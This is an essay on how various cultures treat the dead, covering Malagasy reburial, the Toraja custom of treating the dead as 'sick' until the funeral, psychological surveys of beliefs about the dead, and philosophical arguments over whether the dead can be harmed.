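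Later investigations point to the days just after a death as a time of risk. *Multiple Introductions of Yersinia pestis during Urban Pneumonic Plague Epidemic, Madagascar, 2017* describes a patient who died in the port of Toamasina. Mourners held a wake there, then drove the body to the capital for another. At least six people who attended the second wake or the funeral fell ill. *Community Transmission of Pneumonic Plague, Fenoarivobe, Madagascar, 2022* reports 21 suspected cases, 12 of them fatal, and attributes the spread to contact within households or at gatherings, made worse by late treatment. Neither outbreak shows that old bones are safe. But many families wait about seven years anyway, so the recommendation probably matters most to those who want to bring home someone who died elsewhere.

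Many of the dead wait longer than that because of the cost. When WWRN's reporter met Rakotomalala, the average Malagasy earned about $900 a year, and a shroud cost from $3.50 for synthetic cloth to $110 for fine silk. One fine silk shroud for each of the eighteen bodies in his newer tomb would have cost nearly $2,000, and some bodies received as many as five shrouds. A family that buys the cheap cloth risks offending the ancestors and the guests.

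Rakotomalala is a Catholic and sees no conflict between Sunday Mass and what he did at the tomb. A Carmelite priest, Solofomampionona Razafindrakoto, agreed, comparing the ancestors to saints and their remains to relics. He had said Mass before a famadihana himself. His opinion is not a Church ruling, but according to the report, Catholics often accept the ceremony. Many evangelical Protestants reject it because they find no place for the ancestors in the Bible.

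André Rabeatoandro, an English teacher and born-again Christian, stopped attending reburials after he saw his father's shinbone come through the shroud. He believes Jesus will raise the dead and is willing to wait for that. He kept paying his share of the family's ceremonies for some years, then stopped that too. His cousin said that a man who refuses to turn the ancestors "leaves the family", and Rabeatoandro admitted he missed being with them. His mother, Hélène Razafiarisoa, a Catholic, said she respected his decision, which comes close to releasing him from the duty. She hoped at least some of her nine children would turn her bones.

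## Toraja households that treat the dead as sick

The Toraja of highland Sulawesi often wait years before they put their dead in a tomb. Until the funeral, the dead person stays in the house as *to makula'*, a sick person. Waterson (2009), in *Paths and Rivers*, an ethnography that draws on fieldwork from 1978 onwards, reports that people describe someone in this condition as merely "sick" or "feverish". A French archive note, EHESS's *Biological death or symbolic death?*, translates the term as "the one who is warm".

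### In the house

Pong Masak's body had been in his room for more than eleven years when a photographer visited for Claudio Sieber Photography's *Death rituals of Toraja in Southern Sulawesi, Indonesia*. At lunchtime his son Pairuan told him to wake up, and put a bowl of rice and a glass of water on a table beside the coffin. The South China Morning Post's *Living corpses* describes families who also offer cigarettes. Some families follow an old custom of never leaving the dead person alone.

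Relatives used to preserve the body with smoke, burning pine, citrus and other aromatic leaves under a temporary coffin for a month or two. The people keeping the dead person company politely ignored the smell. Now families usually inject preservatives, although some people told Waterson that these soften the bones. That matters because the bones must go into the family's own tomb for the ancestor to bless the family. A noblewoman called Indo Lai had been dead for three years when a reporter met her for Broadly's *The Best Place on Earth to Die*. Her family had embalmed her with tea and formalin, and she lay fully dressed on a bed with a bowl of rice beside her hand.

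The body lies east to west. Waterson says living people sleep this way, but Nooy-Palm and Schefold, in *Colour and Anti-colour in the Death Ritual of the Toraja*, say they sleep with their heads to the north. The custom may differ between districts. If Waterson is right, the family puts the dead person in a sleeper's position. On either account, the family later turns the body so that the head points south, towards Puya, the land of the dead.

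The time between death and funeral varies widely. Trenchard and Marrier d'Unienville (2019) photographed a man named Suande on the eve of his uncle's funeral, about a month after the death. When they met Alfrida Lantong's family, she had been dead for seven years and her funeral had not yet been held.

Rank accounts for much of the difference. By tradition, commoners and former slaves could have only a one-night funeral, unless they paid the village nobles for the right to a longer one. In Malimbong, in the west, a funeral of nine or more nights has two stages, with some sacrifices soon after the death and the rest months or years later. Someone who receives such a funeral is called *to dipandan*, "one who is laid down". Being treated as sick for years after the heart stopped was therefore largely a privilege of the nobility, though newly wealthy people have since paid for it too.

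### From sick to dead

Nooy-Palm and Schefold describe the highest grade of funeral, the *dirapa'i*. It begins when the priest of the dead beats drums and a gong, and at that moment the sick person becomes *to mate*, a dead person. Six men carry the body from the southern room to the central room and lay it with its head to the south. Women in mourning dress lean on the wrapped body and begin to wail.

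The chief mourners give up rice because it belongs to life, and a woman serves them and the deceased maize, which belongs to death. A second woman watches over the corpse, and her title means "she who gets the maggots out of the corpse". A third woman, a close relative dressed in undyed cloth, is not allowed to leave the dead person's side.

After an interval, the priest beats the drums again to "awaken" the deceased and let him know that his funeral has resumed. The family moves him to the rice barn and covers him in red cloth with gold-leaf figures. Hundreds of people then accompany him to the ceremonial ground, where they raise him into a tower. Buffaloes fight each other in front of the tower, and then the men slaughter them. A *tau-tau*, a wooden effigy about two-thirds life size, goes with him and later stands outside his tomb in the rock.

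The day after the burial, a few relatives dye old clothes black with mud and leaves. This ends the mourning period, and the chief mourners may eat rice again. Another priest sings the story of the dead man's life and gives him a new name, and people now imagine him on his way to Puya. Many months later, a further ritual may turn him into a deity who watches over the rice.

The sources disagree about when the sick person becomes a dead one. Nooy-Palm and Schefold, and the EHESS note, place the change at the start of the first rites. Waterson places it later, when the final rite is approaching and the family turns the body. She lived mainly in the western district of Saluputti, while Nooy-Palm and Schefold watched funerals in Kesu' and Ma'kale, so both accounts may be right for the places they describe.

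Most Toraja are now Christian, and their funerals usually leave out the offerings and the traditional priests, but they still treat the dead as sick until the funeral. *When Death Doesn't Mean Goodbye*, a National Geographic article, describes a dead man named Petrus, who lay in a room with a picture of Jesus on the wall. His family held a Christian service, gave more than a hundred people dinner and lifted him into a coffin. He would stay at home with his wife, Elisabeth, until his funeral four months later, and the family would go on calling him *to makula'*, a sick person, until then.

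### Visiting the dead at the tomb

In Sesean, in the north, whole communities used to hold a ceremony called *ma'nene'* every five to ten years, after the funeral season and before the rice planting. They opened the stone tombs, rewrapped the bones, gave the effigies new clothes and sacrificed pigs and buffaloes to feed the ancestors. People stayed awake all night and might cradle those who had died recently, talk to them and weep over them.

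Waterson found that Protestants disapproved of ma'nene' and that it was becoming rare, although Catholics in Sesean had combined it with All Souls' Day. Huck's *Shooting the strange, uncanny death rituals of the Torajans* describes an event held every August, at which relatives sometimes walk a freshly dressed body round the village. Different villages may take turns, so that a visitor can see one each year, or the custom may have changed.

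In Saluputti, families hold a smaller rite, *ma'paundi'*, to send extra animals to a dead person who received too few at the funeral. Waterson attended one in 1979. A nobleman kept dreaming that his mother complained of being forgotten, and although he was already a Christian, he killed a buffalo for her. While the tomb was open, he rewrapped the bones of other relatives himself. That job belonged to the neighbourhood's hereditary corpse-wrapper, an old man of slave descent who stood at the edge of the gathering. The nobleman pointedly ignored him. He seems to have felt more obligation to his dead mother than to the corpse-wrapper.

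Families still feed and talk to their relatives in these tombs, although they agree that those relatives are dead and nobody calls them sick. So we cannot infer that Pong Masak's son thinks his father is alive from the fact that Pong Masak is given rice every day.

### Why the funeral waits

The simplest explanation for keeping the dead in the house is that a funeral takes a long time to pay for and organise. Ne' Sanda, an elder in Malimbong, gave Waterson the example of a man who leaves five children and three siblings. If each child gives one buffalo, the funeral needs five, or eight if each sibling insists on giving one too. The village council may then press the children to add one for his father's family and one for his mother's. With ten buffaloes, he qualifies for a two-stage funeral and will lie in the house while everyone prepares, but not if the children insist on only five.

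Belksma (1922), in *Upacara pemakaman di kalangan Suku Sa’dan Toraja di Rante Pao*, lists seven kinds of funeral. The poorest required only three eggs or three chickens, which a household would not need years to gather.

The children must also house and feed the guests and list the pigs and buffaloes they bring, since the family will have to repay many of these gifts at other funerals. According to National Geographic, families often wait for relatives who live far away. Pong Masak's family had not agreed on a date in eleven years. Inheritance may make agreement harder. Around Rantepao and Ma'kale, children inherit rice land in proportion to the animals they sacrifice, so an early funeral would favour those who already have buffaloes and give poorer children a reason to ask for more time.

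This explains the length of the wait better than anything else, but it doesn't explain why she spends it at home. The Ngaju also saved for years, but many of them put the corpse in the forest.

A belief about the soul explains this better. The *Living corpses* article says that the spirit stays near the body and craves care. In Waterson's account, the part of a person that survives is the *bombo*, which looks exactly like the person but has no substance. It leaves for Puya once the corpse has gone to the tomb. If the bombo is still nearby until then, it makes sense to feed it.

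But the belief could just as well be a reason to hurry. One buffalo is enough food for the journey, and a slave's bombo presumably managed after a single night, so a family that wants its mother to reach Puya could hold her funeral next week. The belief gives the family a reason to wait only if they think she ought to arrive rich. The animals killed at her funeral go with her, and the family would need time and money to provide more of them, so the explanation from the soul depends on the explanation from cost.

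Conversion to Christianity offers a partial test of whether belief in the soul's journey is the main reason for the large funerals. Christians made up less than 1% of the population in 1930 and under 10% in 1950. Those brought up as Calvinists are not supposed to believe in Puya or expect blessings from ancestors. If belief in the soul's journey were the main reason, the funerals should have shrunk as the churches grew. Instead, they grew from the 1970s onwards, and Waterson concludes that we should look to relations among the living to explain them. The test is only partial because converts may keep old beliefs that their church rejects. Petrus's relative Yokke told National Geographic that the family believe his soul has not left the house, "even though the father is to makula’".

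Grief is the hardest of the three explanations to assess. A widower, Ambe'na Doko, told the anthropologist Jane Wellenkamp that after his wife's death he felt like a crazy person and could not say what he was thinking about in the house. Having her there for a few more months might well help such a man. In one funeral chant, the dead woman asks the living to let go of her as they would let go of the plough at the end of a day's work, so the singers evidently know that letting go is difficult.

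Families probably did not adopt the delay as a treatment for grief, because its length depends on rank. In 1900 a slave's widow had no less to get over than a chief's widow, yet custom allowed her a delay of only one night. The delay may still comfort those who can have it.

For Toraja who hold large funerals, saving up for the buffaloes is a way of mourning. They say that buffaloes "take the place of our pain". When Waterson admitted that Westerners kill no buffaloes for their dead, people were shocked and asked whether Westerners felt no grief.

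These explanations mostly account for different things. Cost and kin explain the length of the wait, and belief in the soul explains the meals, at least in families that hold that belief. Grief may explain why people who could shorten the wait don't always want to. The explanations conflict only about what would happen if one of the reasons disappeared. If a rich cousin had paid for Alfrida Lantong's funeral in 2013, her son Mesak might have held it that year or might have kept her at home a little longer. He told reporters that the family needed money and would miss her, but nothing he said shows which reason mattered more.

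### What "sick" asserts

Toraja families' behaviour shows that they don't mean "sick" as a diagnosis, which would be false. According to National Geographic, the Toraja do not refuse medical treatment for a life-threatening illness. Once a relative has stopped breathing, the family injects formalin, closes the coffin and starts counting buffaloes for the funeral. They do not preserve the body in the hope of reviving it, as people do in cryonics.

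In the Toraja's own stories, the dead cannot recover. A priest, Tato' Dena', told Waterson about a stubborn man who ordered his relatives to wait for his ghost, because he was sure to come back. Four fences surround Puya, each a kind of rule. The man pushed over two, but the third told him that no rule allows the dead to return to life.

A family may still have a false belief about the soul. A man called Henry told Pong Masak's visitors that a dead person's soul "lives on and needs to eat". If there are no souls, Henry is mistaken about souls, not about anyone's health. A guide told Indo Lai's visitor something different, that "the soul rises" and "the body is just clothing", though there was rice beside Indo Lai too.

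The anthropologist Dimitri Tsintjilonis would object to this way of putting the question. In *The flow of life in Buntao* (2004), he criticises earlier writers on Southeast Asian animism for treating it as a set of ideas, a "way of seeing", when it is a "way of being". In *The Death-Bearing Senses in Tana Toraja* (2007), he takes the same approach to death and describes a relationship between the living and the dead that works through the senses. He is right that years of meals and company amount to more than holding an opinion. But Henry and Yokke both introduced their statements about the soul with "we believe", or something close to it, and it is fair to ask whether their beliefs are true.

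Toraja families call the dead "sick" partly out of politeness, and people who sit beside a decaying body without mentioning the smell are being tactful. But the word is more than a euphemism like "passed away", because treating the dead as sick also changes where families put the body, what they feed it and when they wail.

On a more ambitious reading, the Toraja have a different criterion of death. The EHESS note takes this view, saying that the Toraja do not recognise biological death as true death. Pérez Arribas points out in *Torajan Funeral Rites and Cultural Definitions of Death* that medical and legal classifications of brain-dead patients also differ. The sudden changes at the start of the funeral support this reading. Pong Masak and Indo Lai had rice, the food of the living, but under the old rules they would get maize once they were officially dead.

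But the drum cannot mark death for everyone, because the right to have it beaten depends on rank, and the poorest people would then never count as dead. Toraja speakers also use "die" in the ordinary sense. Fritz Basiang, who was thirteen during the influenza pandemic of 1918, recalled that if you buried someone in the morning, someone else "would have died" by noon, so he counted the second person as dead before any funeral. Henry used the word in both ways when he spoke of "the soul of a dead person" and then said that Pong Masak was "not dead yet".

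Henry's remarks make better sense if "sick" names a ritual role. A man on trial is the accused until the court gives its verdict, even if everyone in the room saw him do it. People can say he did it, but they can't yet treat him as a convict. In the same way, Pong Masak's relatives can know that he has died and still have to treat him as sick, with visits and rice, until the funeral gives him the status of a dead man. Yokke's "even though" also fits this reading. Nobody would say of a man with influenza that, even though he is sick, his soul is still in the house. In Yokke's remark, *to makula'* already implies that the listener knows the person has died.

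The criterion reading can still be partly right if this one is correct. This reading suggests that "dead" can mean either that someone has stopped breathing or that they have the standing a funeral confers, and that Alfrida Lantong was dead only in the first sense. A doctor who certified her death in 2012 and a grandchild who called her sick in 2019 would not have contradicted each other. Doctors who disagree about a brain-dead patient, by contrast, may really disagree about whether he is alive.

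The dead could keep the role of a sick person even if people's beliefs about them changed. The wooden effigies called tau-tau have survived a similar change. In the 1980s the synod of the Toraja Church condemned the tau-tau as an idol, and in 1983 three leading pastors were excommunicated after attending a funeral that had one. A decade later, at least some Christians had agreed that it was only a likeness, no different from a photograph, and families continued to commission them. In the same way, a grandmother and her granddaughter may both call Petrus sick, though the grandmother thinks he is hungry and the granddaughter thinks he is with Jesus.

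## What people think the dead can know and feel

Meals and funerals leave it unclear what people believe about the dead, so psychologists have asked people directly. They tell a short story in which someone dies, then ask questions about the dead person, such as whether her heart beats, whether she can see or is hungry, and whether she remembers where her house is or misses her children.

The researchers then compare the answers about the body with the answers about the mind. The division is rough. Hunger, for example, is a feeling that depends on the body, so some studies count it as mental and others as bodily.

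In 2005 Paul Harris and Marta Giménez told 7- and 11-year-olds at secular state schools in Madrid a story about a grandparent's death, then asked which of the grandparent's functions continued. In one version a doctor talks to a child about the death, and in the other a priest does. Children who heard the doctor version said that most functions had stopped. Those who heard the priest version more often said that some continued, especially mental ones. This difference was clearer among the 11-year-olds than the 7-year-olds.

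### A corpse and a tomb in Betania

Harris then tried the test outside Europe with an anthropologist, Rita Astuti. In *Understanding Mortality and the Life of the Ancestors in Rural Madagascar* (2008), they report interviews with the Vezo, a fishing people on Madagascar's west coast. Vezo ancestors appear in dreams to ask for food or complain that their tomb is dirty, and they send illness to descendants who break their taboos. The Vezo also see a lot of death up close. Children squat around the day's catch and poke the fish's eyes and gills, and they crowd in to watch when someone slaughters an ox.

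Astuti interviewed 56 children and adolescents aged 8 to 17 and 46 adults aged 19 to 71, all from the village of Betania. Half of them heard about Rampy, a hard-working man who caught malaria, had four injections in hospital and died three days after he arrived. The other half heard about Rapeto, who had many children and grandchildren. His grandchildren often dream about him, and his family has finished the cross for his tomb. Astuti then asked everyone fourteen questions, seven about the man's body and seven about his mind. (She left one further question, whether he needs to shit, out of the adults' list. Adults who tried it out found it so absurd that they doubted she was serious.)

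People who heard about Rampy's corpse said that 12.1 of the fourteen functions had stopped, on average, compared with 9.9 for those who heard about Rapeto at his tomb. Among the children, 46% said that all fourteen had stopped for Rampy, and 4% said so for Rapeto. Among the adults, the figures were 35% and 17%. About 23 adults heard each story, so the gap between the adult percentages amounts to four people, but the difference in average scores is too large to attribute to chance.

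Both groups thought mental functions were more likely than bodily ones to continue after death. On average, they said that 6.2 of the seven bodily functions had stopped and 4.8 of the seven mental ones. Even for Rapeto, most answers were that the function had stopped. The adults' answers differed from this pattern when they were asked whether the dead man knows his wife's name, remembers where his house is and misses his children. Across the two stories, adults said that an average of 1.25 of these three functions had stopped, while children said 1.95.

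The same adults mostly denied that the dead man could see, hear or feel hungry. This is odd, because the Vezo offer food and rum to ancestors who are angry or unhappy. Either the adults think an ancestor can want food without being hungry, or they weren't thinking about offerings when they answered.

Astuti also asked 18 five-year-olds and 16 seven-year-olds whether various functions of body and mind had stopped in a dead man and a dead bird, with 28 questions in all. The seven-year-olds said that the function had stopped in an average of 22.4 answers, and made no distinction between body and mind or between man and bird. The five-year-olds averaged 14.2, about what guessing would produce, though Vezo children of that age are shy of adults' questions and may have known more than they said.

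Astuti and Harris infer that Vezo children first learn that death ends everything and only later that the dead go on wanting things. Adults do not explain the ancestors to children, partly to protect them from the ancestors' anger, so children have to learn about them from the rites. The inference is plausible, but the seven-year-olds never heard a story about a tomb, and if they had, some might have said that Rapeto, the dead man, misses his grandchildren.

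### One belief or two

Astuti and Harris conclude that the Vezo have two conceptions of death, and that which one comes to mind depends on the setting. In their view, people believe in ancestral spirits while building a tomb or worrying about a dream, but in other settings think of death as total annihilation. They therefore do not think it right to say simply that the Vezo believe in ancestral spirits.

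The interviews do not quite establish this. Each participant heard only one story, so nobody could give conflicting answers about the same man. The stories also differ in more than their setting. Rapeto is an elder with grandchildren and a finished tomb, and Rampy has only just died. On Robert Hertz's theory, Rapeto would be much further along the passage from corpse to ancestor. A Vezo woman who consistently believed that the dead gain their powers gradually would also say that more of Rampy's faculties had stopped than Rapeto's.

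Astuti's fieldwork suggests that the Vezo can treat the same dead person as unable to feel and as able to act. When they prepare a woman's corpse, they wash it in cold water because "it can't feel anything", and they yank at the tangles in her hair. Just before they nail down the coffin, they stand her children in front of it and order them never to call her name again. They keep the children away from the cemetery because they think the dead mother would never let them come back.

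Yet even this behaviour need not be contradictory. Most Vezo adults say that a person's *fanahy*, roughly her spirit, leaves the body for good when she dies. If so, cold water can't hurt her, but her spirit can still take her children. The distinction between body and spirit may also explain some of the interview answers. A Catholic family might say their grandfather is "in the cemetery" or "in heaven", depending on who is asking. Similarly, "he" may mean Rampy's corpse to someone who has just heard about his injections, and Rapeto's spirit to someone who has just heard about dreams. In that case, the story would have changed whom people were talking about but not what they believed.

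Some people express both a biological and a spiritual view of death. *A Sense of Continuity in Mortality?*, a study of science-oriented Finns' views on what follows death, quotes a participant who described the decay of the body and then professed belief in an afterlife of the soul in heaven, adding that this "does not exclude that I believe in science". Another thought that people decay physiologically and continue spiritually. Both were evidently aware of holding the two views and saw no conflict between them.

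One person can think both that the dead are gone and that ancestors want things. The setting affects which of these she says, and she may or may not be contradicting herself.

### Bering's claim about imagination

Jesse Bering proposed in 2002 that people have trouble imagining that a mind has stopped. Nobody can remember having no thoughts at all, the way most of us can remember not being hungry. When we try to imagine a dead person's mind, we have only our own to go on, so we imagine it still having some thoughts or feelings.

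Bering's participants included "extinctivists", people who say that a person's consciousness ends for good at death. More than half of them nevertheless judged that some of a dead man's emotions or knowledge continued, and some said that he would know he was dead. Even those who consistently denied that he had any beliefs or feelings took longer to deny that he loved someone than to deny that he was hungry.

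Bering and David Bjorklund tested children in 2004, using a puppet show about a mouse and an alligator. They argued that children start out expecting the minds of the dead to carry on, and give this up as they learn biology. But Vezo adults credited the dead with more of a mind than Vezo children did, which is the opposite of what this argument predicts. Astuti and Harris point out that in Bering's studies, too, the gap between body and mind persisted or grew as children got older.

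People may find it hard to imagine having no thoughts, but this can't explain every pattern in their answers. *Does the body survive death* compares people in the United States with people in Vanuatu, in the South Pacific. The Americans thought mental functions lasted better after death than bodily ones, whichever story they heard. The participants in Vanuatu said the opposite after hearing a religious story.

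### The same grandmother in 24 countries

In the largest test so far, *Does She Still Love and Feel Hungry?*, Hoogeveen, Altay and colleagues asked 10,195 adults in 24 countries about a story in which Bill's grandmother, who used to walk in the park with him and cook his favourite food, falls ill and dies. Half the participants read that a doctor told Bill she was dead, and half that a priest, or the local equivalent, told him she was with God. Both groups read about the same grandmother, so the study avoids the difference between Rampy and Rapeto.

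The table gives the percentage who said yes to each of the six questions, across both versions of the story. China had among the highest figures and Turkey among the lowest.

| Can she still... | All 24 countries | China | Turkey |
|---|---|---|---|
| love Bill? | 59 | 82 | 28 |
| want to talk to him? | 42 | 63 | 18 |
| know his favourite food? | 42 | 50 | 21 |
| hear his voice? | 33 | 34 | 17 |
| have a working brain? | 11 | 27 | 7 |
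| be hungry? | 5 | 11 | 2 |

The results supported two earlier findings. In all 24 countries, people said more often that love, wishes and knowledge continued after death than that hunger, hearing and a working brain did. Participants who read about the priest were also an estimated 9.8% more likely to say that something continued, an effect that was clear in every country except Morocco. There was less support for Bering's finding about extinctivists. Among atheists who denied an afterlife, 16.9% said that at least one state continued, far fewer than the majority Bering found, though he had used a different set of questions.

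Although about 68% of all the answers about the dead grandmother were no, 61% of participants thought that something continued, and for most of them this included her love. The other 39% answered no to all six questions. That was the most common response in 19 countries, with China, India, Japan, Romania and Singapore the exceptions.

Barrett and colleagues had reached a similar result in 2021 with six populations, including small-scale societies. Most people's answers were that even love and knowledge end at death. The researchers concluded that people are "intuitive materialists", whose first thought is that the mind stops when the body does. Shtulman (2022), in *Religion as a Testing Ground for Cognitive Science*, takes a similar view. He says that two of the six populations, the Shuar of Ecuador and villagers in Ukraine, did not reliably distinguish mind from body and thought that everything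 stopped. But Hoogeveen and colleagues describe the small-scale societies in the same study as showing the usual gap between mind and body. Both accounts agree that most answers favoured cessation.

An earlier abstract of the 24-country study also concluded that intuitive materialism was the norm across cultures. The later version says only that both views are widespread. The answers support no more than that, because an adult who ticks "no" after reading a story may be giving her first thought or something she learned at school.

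The psychologist Iris Berent still defends the idea that people intuitively separate mind from body. According to *The "Hard Problem of Consciousness" Arises from Human Psychology*, people asked about an afterlife think knowledge is among the things most likely to survive, but people asked about a replica of someone's body think it is among the least likely to carry over. In *How to tell a dualist?*, Berent suggests that our sense of self may be contradictory. If she is right, people's responses to a story about a funeral will show only part of what they think a person is.

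### What a yes means

Only one in ten adults in mainland China told surveyors they believed in ghosts, but 82% of the Chinese participants in the 24-country study said that Bill's grandmother still loved him. Those participants were an online panel of 390 people with an average age of 32, so the figures are not strictly comparable. Japan has a similar gap. *Sociodemographic variations of belief in life after death across 22 Countries*, which draws on nationally representative samples, reports that 21% of people in Japan believed in life after death, the lowest share of any country in that study. In the 24-country study, 75% of the Japanese participants said that the grandmother still loved Bill.

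Many of the people who said that Bill's dead grandmother still loves him may not have meant that she was somewhere having feelings. Hoogeveen and colleagues suggest that "she still loves him" can be a way of saying that their bond lasts, and that answering no sounds cold because it means saying she no longer loves him. Others may have played along with the story, as readers do with a fairy tale, or as some mourners may when they act "as if" the dead were present.

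A questionnaire can also miss beliefs that people have. About 19% of the participants said they believed in life after death at least somewhat, but answered no to all six questions about the grandmother. Perhaps they thought only some people have an afterlife, or that the dead forget their families, or they weren't paying attention. Only about 6% did the reverse.

We also can't tell from a yes or no answer how firmly someone holds a belief, or whether she would act on it. Shtulman describes an experiment by Barrett and Keil in which nearly all the participants said, when asked directly, that God knows everything and is everywhere. They then read a story in which God listens to two birds at an airport while a jet lands. When they retold it from memory, some said that God could no longer hear the birds. The story had described God in very human terms, which may have encouraged the mistake.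 Still, people who sincerely give the official answer may rely on a different idea a few minutes later.

People's actions are not a simple guide to what they believe either, since a Merina man may rewrap his dead partly because his relatives expect it. An interviewer who asked him whether the dead feel cold would learn something she could not learn from watching the ceremony, though watching it would give her some idea of how much he was prepared to do for them.

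None of the questions in Betania or in the 24-country study was about harm. Someone may think that Bill's grandmother still loves him but that nothing he does can hurt her now, or may answer no to all six questions and still think that Bill would wrong her by breaking a promise he made to her.

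## Posthumous interests in Western philosophy

Suppose Bill's dead grandmother, from the 24-country questionnaire, was called Edith. In 2010 she asked him to burn her diaries after her death, and he promised he would. She died in 2015, and in 2018 he sold the diaries to a publisher. Philosophers who write about such cases usually assume that there is no afterlife, so Edith never finds out. Many people would still say that Bill has done something to her, but it is hard to explain how he could have.

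In this debate, an interest is something a person has a stake in, so that she is better or worse off depending on how it fares. A posthumous interest is one she forms in life that other people can fulfil or thwart after her death. If she had such an interest in her privacy, for example, someone who violates it after her death harms her. Aristotle reports the view that dishonour or his children's bad luck can be bad for a dead man, as it can for a living man who hasn't heard of it. But Heathwood (2026), in *Posthumous Harm*, suggests that nobody discussed the question at length until the American philosopher Joel Feinberg did in 1974.

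### The argument against posthumous harm

The opposing argument goes back to Epicurus, who said that death is nothing to us, because while we exist it has not come, and once it has come we do not exist. Applied to events after death, the argument runs:

1. Any harm to a person comes either while she is alive or after her death.
2. Harm needs a subject, so nothing can harm a person at a time when she does not exist.
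3. The dead do not exist.
4. So nothing can harm a person after her death (from 2 and 3).
5. A later event cannot change the past, so an event after a person's death cannot harm her while she is alive.
6. So no event after a person's death harms her (from 1, 4 and 5).

If this is right, Bill's sale did not harm Edith in 2018, when she no longer existed, or in 2010, when the sale had not happened. The argument is valid, so anyone who thinks he harmed her has to reject a premise. The premise that harm needs a subject requires only that the person exist when she is worse off, which may be long after the cause. A company that dumps toxic waste can harm a girl born nearby two years later, because she exists by the time she falls ill.

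### Whether anyone is there to harm

People who believe in an afterlife hold that the dead still exist. If Edith, who has died, can see her diaries in a bookshop, their sale can upset her as it would upset a living woman, and there is no special puzzle about how it could harm her.

Some philosophers who don't believe in an afterlife still deny that people stop existing when they die. Fred Feldman thinks that people usually go on existing for a while as corpses. Our talk of "dead people" in a morgue does little to show this, since we also call Socrates a dead person, and his corpse disappeared long ago. Even if people do survive as corpses, they can be harmed in that state only if a corpse can be better or worse off. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Death* (2002) makes this point with a shoe, which exists and lacks all sorts of good things but is none the worse for it. To be harmed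 at a given time, something must be able to have the goods or evils that make up well-being at that time. The same objection applies to Christopher Frugé's earlier proposal that we survive death as abstract objects.

In *Are there dead persons?*, Patrick Stokes instead starts from Marya Schechtman's theory that a person is whatever our practical and ethical judgements treat as a single unit, which includes infants and patients in a permanent vegetative state. Stokes argues that by the same reasoning the dead are still persons, and he counts this in the theory's favour because we do treat them as having moral claims. But the argument against posthumous harm casts doubt on whether we are right to treat them this way. It is also unclear how people would wrong Edith by no longer treating her as a person if she is one only because they treat her as one. Oyowe's comparison of ancestors to money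 had the same difficulty.

### Feinberg's surviving interests

Feinberg at first accepted that harm needs a subject. In papers of 1974 and 1977, he said that the true subjects of harm are interests, and that some of a person's interests survive her. He distinguished the fulfilment of a want, which is the wanted thing happening, from the satisfaction a person feels when she believes it has happened. After her death, Edith could never feel satisfied about the diaries, but burning them would still have fulfilled her wish.

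Feinberg's best argument starts with a living man whose enemy slanders him to people he will never meet. Neither the slander nor its effects ever reach him. Feinberg thought this harmed the man, because he had an interest in his good name as well as in not having his feelings hurt. If the slander can harm him without his knowing about it, it is hard to see why it should matter if he had died the week before. Thomas Nagel described a similar case, in which a man's friends betray him and ridicule him behind his back but are always polite to his face.

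Ernest Partridge replied in 1981 that an interest must belong to somebody. While Edith was alive, the fate of the diaries mattered to her. After her death it may matter to Bill or to the publisher, but it no longer matters to Edith, so there is no interest of hers left to thwart. Partridge also objected that Feinberg himself had written that a being without awareness, desires or aims can have no interests.

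In 1984, Feinberg gave up the idea that interests themselves are harmed, because it treated each interest as if it "were a little person in its own right". He now said that the victim is the person as she was while alive. Bill's victim, for example, is the woman he made the promise to. This position still assumes that harm needs a subject, and it faces the objection that nobody can change the past.

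### How a sale in 2018 can bear on 2010

George Pitcher defended the same position in a 1984 article. He distinguished the ante-mortem person, the dead person as she was in life, from the post-mortem person, who is now "mouldering, perhaps, in a grave" (quoted in *How to conceive the dignity of the dead?*). *Ethics and metaphysics of cadaveric organ conscription for transplantation* reports general agreement that the remains themselves cannot be harmed. Franchitti's *I Owe It to Her*, a 2026 article in a student journal, also begins from Pitcher's distinction and quotes his question of how anyone could wrong "so much dust".

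According to Pitcher, a later event can harm a living person by making something true of her. For example, in 2010 Edith wants Bill to burn her diaries after her death. Whether she will get what she wants depends on what he does after she dies. When Bill sells the diaries in 2018, he makes it true that in 2010 she wanted something that was never going to happen. The sale has no effect on her brain, her mood or anything else in 2010.

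Heathwood compares this to a woman who lights a cigarette and announces that it is the last she will ever smoke. Five years later she smokes another. The second cigarette makes it true that the first wasn't her last, but it causes nothing to happen to the first. It doesn't change the past either, because the first cigarette was never her last, although nobody could have known that at the time. In the same way, Edith does not switch from unharmed to harmed in 2018. Feinberg said explicitly that in such a case the harm was real all along.

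The comparison explains how Edith's desire can be a frustrated one in 2010. To show that she was harmed, Pitcher also needs the principle that a person with a frustrated desire is worse off for it at the time she has it. James Stacey Taylor accepts that later events can make earlier statements true or false, but says that defenders of posthumous harm still have to show that harming can work in the same way. Heathwood answers that if the sale makes Edith's desire a frustrated one, and a frustrated desire is bad for whoever has it, then Edith was worse off in 2010, and neither step involves backward causation. The answer succeeds, but Taylor, a hedonist, can still reject the principle, in which case the disagreement is about what makes a life go well rather than about time.

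Joan Callahan objected that if the harm dates from 2010, Bill is already to blame for it then, eight years before he does anything wrong. Raymond Belliotti replied that people can start to blame Bill when he sells the diaries, even if the harm is older. His reply seems right, because blame and harm often have different dates, as with the company that dumped the waste, which was to blame before the girl was born.

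It still sounds odd to say that Edith suffered the harm in 2010, when she trusted Bill and may have been happy. Harriet Baber avoids this by dating the harm to 2018, when Edith no longer existed, and rejecting the premise that harm needs an existing subject. But dating harm by the event rather than the desire has strange results in other cases. In an example of Heathwood's, a woman becomes a baseball fan and starts to wish that her team had won the World Series in 2018. On this view, the team's defeat was bad for her in 2018, before she cared about baseball.

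Others drop the assumption that every harm has a date. Steven Luper explains how this might work in his Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy article. An event is bad for a person if it makes her life as a whole worse than it would otherwise have been, and a whole life need not be worse on any particular day. Heathwood doubts that this can be true of all harms, since a headache is plainly bad for someone while it hurts. He thinks it would be arbitrary to make an exception only for harms after death. Still, a defender of posthumous harm who finds 2010 an implausible date can say that the sale made Edith's life worse without assigning the harm a date.

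### Changes that leave a person as she was

Christopher Belshaw argues that what philosophers call merely relational changes never harm anyone on their own. When Bill grew taller than Edith, for example, she became the shorter of the two, though nothing about her had changed. In Belshaw's view, a person is harmed only if she herself changes for the worse or is prevented from enjoying a change for the better. Bill's sale does neither to Edith. It thwarts a desire she once had, but Belshaw denies that this harms her in 2018 or that it harmed her earlier, when she formed the desire.

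This position is stronger than Epicurus's because it allows that death itself is usually bad for the person who dies. Death does change her, and it prevents the good years she would otherwise have had. But Belshaw also has to say that the man in Nagel's example, whose friends secretly despise him, suffers no harm.

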